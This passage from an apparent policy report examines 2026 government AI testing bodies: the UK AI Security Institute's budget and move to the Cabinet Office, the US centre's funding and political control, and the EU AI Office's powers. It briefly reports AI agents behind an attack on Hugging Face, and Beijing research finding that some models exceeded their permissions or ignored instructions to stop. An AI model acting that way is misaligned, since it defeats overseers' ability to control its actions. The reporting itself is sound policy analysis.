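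Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. In October the institute invited expressions of interest in the post of research director, which Summerfield had held in June. By 30 November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had been an AI adviser to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit.

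AISI replaced its interim director and lost its full-time technology chief within about six months. Hogarth, who has chaired the project since 2023, has provided some continuity. Leung, who played a leading part in setting up the institute, still advises it.

### Inside government, without legal powers

No statute sets out AISI's duties, protects its independence or gives it powers. In June 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke reported in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* that the institute was becoming an arm's length body, a public organisation that works at some distance from ministers. The firm also expected it to have an important role under any future AI law. But in October 2026 the institute's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

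On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he was breaking up DSIT and dividing its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the use of AI in the civil service.

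This puts the institute closer to the prime minister's office. Leung's two jobs had already linked the two, and she is now security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, which shares its name with the 2023 team but has a different role. The new taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and is responsible for the government's overall AI strategy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. A worrying test result therefore has a short route to the people who could act on it, but this does not oblige them to act.

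Critics of the move include people who built the earlier arrangements. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million at the outset, plus lost productivity. Critics in Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* feared a weaker focus on AI safety. Ministers gave AISI a large funding increase in the October Budget, three months after the move, which is some evidence against that fear, although more money does not make up for losing staff.

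AISI's link with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend against cyber-attacks, became more practical in October 2026. Narayan announced that the two bodies and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, for example, the NCSC would know how to isolate the affected computers, while AISI would have a better idea of what the agent might try next.

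The institute cannot order developers to hand over their models, so it relies on their agreement to test models before release. In 2026 it also needed the consent of the US government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Testing resumed after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

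A British law might not have prevented that interruption. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but if the US government forbade the developer to cooperate, the developer might withdraw from the British market. A law would help more when a company was unwilling to cooperate and its own government had no objection to testing.

Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that, in the same speech, Narayan urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, though he had no power to enforce this. He also discussed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law that would help protect essential services. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the bill would be amended, while Qazinform reported only that the government would consider amendments. The plans included ways to identify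 and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials would learn more about failures that had already happened, but AISI would not gain a right to test models in advance.

Voluntary access has an advantage, because a company under a legal order might disclose only what the order required. AISI says its close collaborations with developers give it privileged access to their development approaches and allow it to support their safety decisions.

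But the wider government, like the voluntary testers, is under pressure not to offend developers. When AISI changed its name in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to continue working with it and, in the same statement, looked forward to exploring uses for the company's Claude models in British public services. The government was therefore testing the models of a company that hoped to become its supplier. There is no evidence that this affected a test. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the body as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

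### What the institute costs

Press reports often give two budget figures for AISI. The column in Mint that put its annual budget at about £66 million, for example, also credited it with £240 million from the government in 2025. The two figures can't be added together, and the institute did not receive £240 million in a single year.

The £240 million is a total for four years. Ministers allocated it in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead. It was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and Highways Magazine says the £2 billion covers 2026/27 to 2029/30. The £66 million was a separate budget for 2025/26, the financial year ending in March 2026.

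DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures that October. The table below combines them with the taskforce's initial funding and the increase reported in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Announced | Amount | Years covered | Was it new money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money for the taskforce | Yes |
| Published October 2025 | £66 million | 2025/26 | The existing annual budget |
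| June 2025 | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year | A new allocation, but at a lower yearly rate |
| October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | Yes, in addition to the £240 million |

The £240 million, which ministers presented as an investment, did not pay for growth. Four more years at the 2025/26 rate would have cost £264 million, £24 million more than planned. DSIT noted that the money was meant to "maintain current operations". Prices will also rise while the budget stays at £60 million a year. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only about as much as £56.5 million in 2026/27.

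AISI still advertised £66 million per financial year on its website in June 2026, although the planned budget had fallen to £60 million that April. DSIT had warned that its figures were a guide, because it might move money between years or away from programmes that underspent or performed poorly.

The extra £120 million reverses the decline and, added to the £240 million, makes £360 million. HM Treasury describes it as additional, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) also counts it as new money. techUK represents technology companies and had lobbied for the increase, so it was not a neutral judge of the Budget.

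HM Treasury did not say which years the £120 million covers, although it specified three years for a smaller sum in the same announcement. AISI's new annual budget will therefore be unknown until the government publishes a schedule. If AISI received the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. A longer period would mean a smaller annual rise.

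Even £100 million would be a small part of British research spending. DSIT planned to give the Met Office, the national weather service, £327 million in 2026/27, more than five times AISI's £60 million.

### The October 2026 package

The increase for AISI was part of a much larger set of AI measures. HM Treasury announced most of them on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, after a series of alarming incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the shutdown of websites worldwide on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

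Reported totals range from "£600m+" to "£700m+". The amounts listed below, which come from HM Treasury's announcement, techUK's list and the Budget measures in Professional Security (2026), add up to about £740 million.

| Measure | Amount | What it pays for | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards | AI safety capacity |
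| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigation of, and response to, incidents with rogue AI agents | AI safety capacity |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | AI tools to detect and track biological threats | Biological defence |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | Biological defence |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | Cyber defence |
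| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, with £25 million for British innovators | Cyber defence and industry |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies | Industry |
| Sovereign AI procurement | £80 million | Research contracts to solve public-sector problems | Industry |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Skills in chip design | Industry |
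| Growth and adoption | £128 million | Local partnerships, public-sector projects, a prize and economic research | AI use and economic policy |

Only the money for AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit clearly adds to the government's ability to understand and control AI systems. Together they receive £160 million, a little over a fifth of the total.

The National Agentic Security Unit could give the government its own investigators for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But its legal powers will matter at least as much as the £40 million, because without a right to demand a company's records, the unit would have to wait for the company to invite it, as METR did.

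The AI Biosecurity Lab is harder to classify. Narayan said it would help Britain lead the world in AI safety and security, and it may study dangers that more powerful AI systems create. But HM Treasury describes its main task as using AI to detect and monitor biological threats, which would be worthwhile even if no AI model ever helped anyone make a weapon. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that the government had yet to give details of the lab's remit and operations.

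If the lab also tests whether models can assist with biological weapons, it will build safety capacity and overlap with AISI's chemical and biological team. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits, separate from the £165 million for biosecurity.

Attackers may use AI to find flaws in software, and the NERV Centre and the National Cyber Shield are meant to help defenders find and fix those flaws sooner. These measures can reduce the harm from AI misuse, but they do not assess whether a particular model is safe.

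Infosecurity Magazine reports that government officials had already used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, which they then repaired. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) says the NCSC had already announced the Cyber Shield in May.

Professional Security also lists £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. This probably includes the £130 million for the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield, so the table omits it to avoid counting the same money twice. The table also omits £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, and an NCSC training centre in Manchester that had no published price.

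The Sovereign AI money goes mainly to industry. Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the original £500 million fund existed to help British companies grow. HM Treasury's October announcement put the procurement scheme at £60 million, but techUK's later list has £80 million. The higher figure fits the Budget, which gave Sovereign AI £140 million in total. Some of the scheme's contracts will cover AI security and assurance, and the government could gain useful testing tools, but the companies keep most of the expertise.

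### Money for existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply the rules of their own fields, so the Information Commissioner's Office deals with AI that misuses personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in banking. Regulators like these, along with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, are responsible for the bias cases that AISI no longer focuses on.

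Regulators have received far less money for AI skills than AISI has. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help them develop the expertise and tools to deal with AI. Split equally among ten regulators, that would have been £1 million each, enough for a small team for a few years. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee called the sum clearly insufficient. In January 2025 the government's own AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended funding regulators to expand their AI capabilities, and described some of the needs as urgent.

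The October 2026 announcement included no separate funding for this. Regulators may benefit indirectly, for example by hiring people who trained at the new centre in Manchester or by using methods that AISI publishes. techUK also pointed out that the government has a plan to develop independent companies that check AI systems but did not give it a dedicated budget.

This weakens the case for the division of labour behind the 2025 change of remit. AISI can reasonably leave biased lending software to the regulators who know lending, but those regulators also need people who can examine a model. AISI's funding increase in October 2026 was twelve times the total offered to all the regulators in 2024.

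## What has happened to the United States centre that tests AI models?

The US centre is about as old as AISI and started with much the same job. It has had far less money, and between April and July 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its test results. The centre belongs to NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate AI companies. Whittlestone and Clark had cited NIST's facial recognition tests as an example of public measurement.

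### Three names in three years

President Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in October 2023 as part of an executive order on AI. According to EA Crux Project, an unsigned wiki that calls for some caution, the institute reached agreements on 29 August 2024 that gave it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that November it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK's AISI. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the institute carried on.

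In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new body as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. The Department of Commerce and SSTI, which reprinted part of the department's announcement, give its main tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
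- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators;
- look for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems;
- work on evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Most of these tasks would have suited the earlier institute, but the last is closer to trade diplomacy than to testing. A body that defends American companies against foreign rules is in an awkward position when it finds a serious fault in an American model, because a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify those rules.

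On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The change gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's role in the same sentence as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a new mandate, this one appears to have changed only the name.

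### Ten million dollars a year

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends.

For 2026, Congress agreed on "up to" $10 million for the centre, MeriTalk reported. This is part of a larger sum for NIST's AI research, which Federal Budget IQ quotes as "no less than $55,000,000". The most the centre can receive is therefore about 18% of the minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole.

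The centre's annual budget of $10 million is a very small part of NIST's. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts NIST's 2026 budget at $1,847.1 million, of which $663.2 million was for local projects that members of Congress had chosen. The centre's budget is less than 1% of the rest. According to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026), NIST also awarded $20 million in December 2025 for two AI centres run with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. That is twice the testing centre's annual budget. One of the two MITRE centres promotes AI in manufacturing and the other works on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

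The centre may have had about $15 million in 2026, made up of its regular $10 million and half of a two-year loan. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported the $10 million loan, which came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it runs out after two years and agencies normally have to pay back at least some of the money.

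The loan probably also explains why comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times the US centre's funding, while the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two outlets roughly agree on what Britain spends, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the US centre employs a few dozen people.

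### What the bills of 2026 would authorise

In US law, an authorisation permits a programme and may set a spending ceiling, while an appropriation provides the money. If Congress authorises $20 million a year for the centre and then appropriates $10 million, the centre gets $10 million. Congress can also appropriate money without a specific authorisation, as it has for this centre, whose responsibilities are not written into any statute.

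H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, a total of $120 million, and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

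The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called his own figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want a higher figure to endanger the bill later. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have voted for the larger sum.

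Despite that support, the committee did not adopt the amendment. Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, gives a procedural reason. House rules stop a bill from allocating an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. The Science Committee could therefore write the centre's duties but could not raise its authorised funding to match them. The sources told Transformer that the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call described an amendment that Obernolte offered and withdrew. He may have presented it for discussion, knowing that it could not go to a vote.

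A month later, at a hearing on 22 July, Obernolte still thought the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". OpenAI had announced the day before that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology official, agreed that the centre could use more resources but did not name a sum.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced on 26 February 2026, would give the centre a legal basis and expand the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024.

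The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. In July Transformer judged that this left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan had not yet introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. H.R. 9363 could keep a move under consideration, because it calls for a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. But any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027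 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The fiscal 2027 budget

The Trump administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal, both NIST officials, presented the request on 16 June 2026. They did not explain why their $11.0 million starting figure is $1 million higher than the appropriation.

The centre would use the money to test commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, to study Chinese frontier models and to assess AI progress. The request also links the increase to "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors and the worldwide adoption of American AI, so not all of the $17 million should be counted as safety spending.

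Congress had not enacted this figure, or any other for fiscal 2027, by late November.

| Stage | For the centre | For NIST as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | Up to $10 million | $1,847.1 million |
| Fiscal 2027, president's request | $28.0 million | $854.0 million |
| Fiscal 2027, House bill | No separate line in NIST's comparison | $1,299.8 million |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate draft | No figure in the committee's summary | $1.1 billion |

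The president's request would raise the centre's budget while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House bill would cut those programmes to about $725 million, which is $119 million below the 2026 level according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. An increase for the centre might therefore mean less money for the NIST scientists it works with. The House ceiling that limited Obernolte's amendment suggests that House appropriators had no more than $20 million in mind for the centre, although the ceiling doesn't commit them to spending that much.

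The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The summary from the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists AI among several fields that NIST's $1.1 billion would support. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the bill was still a draft for a committee meeting, and that the chair had not announced whether or when it would take place.

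Meanwhile, the government was funded by a stopgap law that largely continued 2026 spending levels and was due to expire on 11 December. If the centre is also held to its 2026 level, it can spend about $2 million between 1 October and that date. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* shows that the White House was already sending Congress requests for the next stopgap. Another stopgap on the same terms would keep the centre at about $10 million a year, regardless of the president's budget request.

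### Two directors and the end of published reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic but did not say who had given that explanation.

His successor, Chris Fall, came from inside the Commerce Department, where he had advised the deputy secretary. Fall resigned after three months. A department spokesperson confirmed the resignation on 20 July, and an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On the same day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Nothing suggests the two events were connected, but the centre had no permanent director when the incident became public.

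Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director two weeks after NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as its head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman still held both jobs in early November.

The centre also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, though two unnamed sources told Transformer that the testing continued.

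Before the halt, the centre had published work that outsiders could use. The NIST website lists among its recent work an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration test models before federal agencies buy them. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding everything. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press in November.

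The centre also had little influence on the biggest decisions of 2026. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer attributed the outcome to a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and a former White House AI adviser. The centre appears to have tested one of the models days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer found little sign that the centre's tests affected the outcome.

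AISI had a more visible effect on the same models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. This is only indirect evidence, because the companies choose what to include and the centre may have reported its findings privately. But it is consistent with the difference in staff and funding between the two bodies.

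### The reported line to the White House

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff and did not publicly identify the office.

The White House has been taking more direct control of AI policy. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its four named leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department,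 which houses the centre.

Critics of the reported arrangement fear that officials might change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such decisions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice is more concerned about secrecy. He thinks the make-up of the new force will make model safety a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

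Others see an opportunity, because a centre that reports to people close to Trump could become more prominent and perhaps receive more money. The export-control episode partly supports this view, since the president's advisers decided what happened to Anthropic's models, and they can only take test results into account if they see them. The British government publicly made a similar choice when it moved AISI to the Cabinet Office.

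The argument about money is weaker, because the administration had asked for $28.0 million months before anyone reported the White House link, and Congress, not the president, has to approve the request.

The centre already had little independence. It was under the Commerce Department when the White House removed Burns and when the administration stopped the reports. The new danger is that an informal arrangement leaves few records. If a White House aide telephones to ask for a change to an assessment, Congress may never learn of it, and without published reports, outsiders cannot compare the result with their own tests. A formal, public reporting line would at least make clear who was responsible.

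### What more money would fix

When the Commerce Department reorganised the centre in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked lawmakers to ensure that it had "sufficient resources and authority". The centre has since had too little of both, and a larger budget would solve only some of its problems.

More money would allow the centre to test more models, and more thoroughly. Thoroughness matters most for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To learn whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way, an evaluator has to examine every step. METR's team could not do this unaided for the Hugging Face attack, and a centre with a few dozen people could not do it for every important model.

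It would also help with recruitment. The centre has some highly regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work on alignment at OpenAI. Kratsios told the July hearing that the government needs an organisation that can attract talented people for limited "tours of duty", and that this costs money. But federal hiring rules restrict what the centre can offer, and the cap in H.R. 9363 could prevent it from hiring experts even if it had the money.

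It is harder to say whether the right sum is $28 million or $100 million. The larger figure would give the centre a slightly bigger budget than AISI, which is a reasonable target for the country where most of the leading developers are based. But Obernolte has admitted that the figure is an estimate, and nobody has published a costed plan to support it. A first increase to $28 million would more than double the budget, and the centre would probably need time to find enough good people even for an increase of that size.

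Money would not make anyone act on the centre's findings, because federal officials and developers have no legal duty to listen to it and its testing agreements are voluntary. A budget of $100 million would not have protected Burns's job or lifted the halt on publication, and the export-control decision might well have been the same.

H.R. 9363 would put the centre into law, which should make it harder for an administration to abolish. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the bill would let the centre do much the same work as now, perhaps slightly more and slightly better. Transformer adds that the stability might help it attract talent. That would be useful, but developers could still refuse a test. A legal duty to publish assessments, with an exception for dangerous details, would cost little and address the halt more directly than more funding would.

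The centre's purpose is also becoming less clear. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, although the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are supposed to hire their own evaluators. One answer is in the Great American AI Act, under which the centre would license those evaluators and check their work.

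That would give the centre authority over auditors, though not over developers. It would also add a great deal of work. Obernolte argued in June that even the duties in H.R. 9363, which do not include licensing, were too many for $20 million a year.

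## What have other governments built, and can they share the work?

The European Union's AI Office can require a developer to answer questions and, if the answers are not enough, can test the model itself. Neither AISI nor the US centre has this power. Most other governments with a testing body have attached it to a research institute, a university or a technical agency, and given it no legal powers over developers. Few of these bodies could examine every important model alone, so they have begun to share methods, tests and a review of the science.

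### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces much of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In February 2024, before the office opened, Euronews (2024) reported that it would need about 100 staff. The Commission planned to recruit 80 from elsewhere and transfer 20 of its own. The Commission did not expect extra money for the office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget, and countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden wanted to know how it would redistribute existing funds.

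The office has since grown beyond that plan. In a reply to the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said it had more than 140 staff, more than 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The smaller number is the better measure of the EU's capacity to test frontier models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. Four deal mainly with research, innovation and the use of AI in fields such as health, and only the safety and regulation units do work comparable to that of a testing body or a regulator.

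Reports differ slightly on the size of the safety team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people in late July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that an additional 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. The numbers are so close that both outlets may have meant the same team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present safety unit.

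The office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can use them in stages:

1. It sends the developer a formal request for information, with a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, and can request access for that purpose.
3. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it. In extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

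Developers that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

The office sent its first requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material. A large part of the first enforcement effort therefore concerned copyright and transparency rather than dangerous capabilities.

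The office also learns from a questionnaire only what a company knows and chooses to write down. To check the answers, the office needs somewhere to run the models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade report from September, describes the Commission as still working on its own secure test environments, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU therefore had the authority to test models before it had finished building the environments to test them in.

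The office does have other sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on the developers' models. An employee who knew that a company's monitoring had failed could tell the office directly. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing.

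The office's workload is also growing. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a 2026 amendment extended its supervision to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border management. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems, and the Commission has acknowledged that this will work only if member states give them adequate resources. A weak authority in one country therefore leaves a gap in EU enforcement, even if the office itself is strong.

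### Institutes without legal powers

Canada, France and Singapore chose cheaper arrangements. The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute conducts much of its research through the National Research Council, a public laboratory, and CIFAR, which funds university scientists. France created its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 without setting up a new legal entity. INESIA coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, a computing research institute, a measurement laboratory and a team of digital experts who serve French regulators. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

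The table describes each body as its government first set it up or announced it. A dash means the table has no figure, though the government may have published one. The table gives staff numbers only for the EU's body.

| Body | Form | Money announced at the start | Main work or an example of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (2024) | Regulator inside the European Commission | — | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
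| Canada (2024) | Government institute that works through a public laboratory and universities | C$50 million over five years | Research, and advice on what testers should publish |
| France (2025) | Coordinator of existing public bodies | — | Evaluation, and advice on testing with few resources |
| Singapore (2024) | University research centre | — | Testing methods, including tests in several languages |
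| Japan (2024) | Unit hosted by a public technical agency | — | Guides to evaluation and to attacking a model's safeguards |
| South Korea (2024) | Part of a state-funded research institute | — | Research and evaluation |
| India (2025) | Hub that links universities and other institutions | — | Research suited to Indian languages and conditions |
| Australia (announced 2025) | Government institute | A$29.9 million, period missing | Testing, and advice to existing regulators |
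| China (2025) | Association of research institutions | — | Research and contact with foreign institutes |

Only the AI Office has its own power to demand information from developers. The others depend on developers' goodwill, on regulators elsewhere in their governments, or on models that anyone can download.

A technical agency such as Japan's is well placed to write guidance, because companies that would resist an inspector may welcome a free manual, but it will not necessarily find out whether they followed it. A hub such as India's or France's can start quickly, since the laboratories already have staff and equipment. It is weaker in an emergency, because universities have students to teach and grants to finish, and a coordinator cannot order them to put that work aside for a model that comes out in three weeks. A research institute can spend a year developing a better test, which a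 regulator with a legal deadline rarely can, but it may be little help to a minister who needs an answer within days.

These differences show in what the institutes publish. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper from each of the three. Singapore's researchers discussed how to test a whole system and not just the model inside it. A hospital's chatbot, for example, combines a model with patient records, instructions and other software, and a test of the model alone would miss failures caused by the other parts.

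The French paper considered how to test when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited. It advises first settling which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. For example, if a ministry will buy a translation tool whatever the test shows, the testers should spend their time on something else.

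The Canadians argued for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding details such as test questions about weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards.

### China's institutes

China has several institutes but no single counterpart to AISI. In 2025, Chinese research institutions formed an association to work with foreign institutes. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) does its own testing. Its researchers gave AI agents long tasks in simulated operating systems and databases. Some models exceeded their permissions or ignored a human instruction to stop.

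That finding appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment led jointly by the head of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. Chinese and European scientists can evidently still work together on this subject, although China does not belong to the main international network of institutes.

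### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership does not require a separate institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office in Africa, so Kenya takes part without one. India has an institute but was not a founding member.

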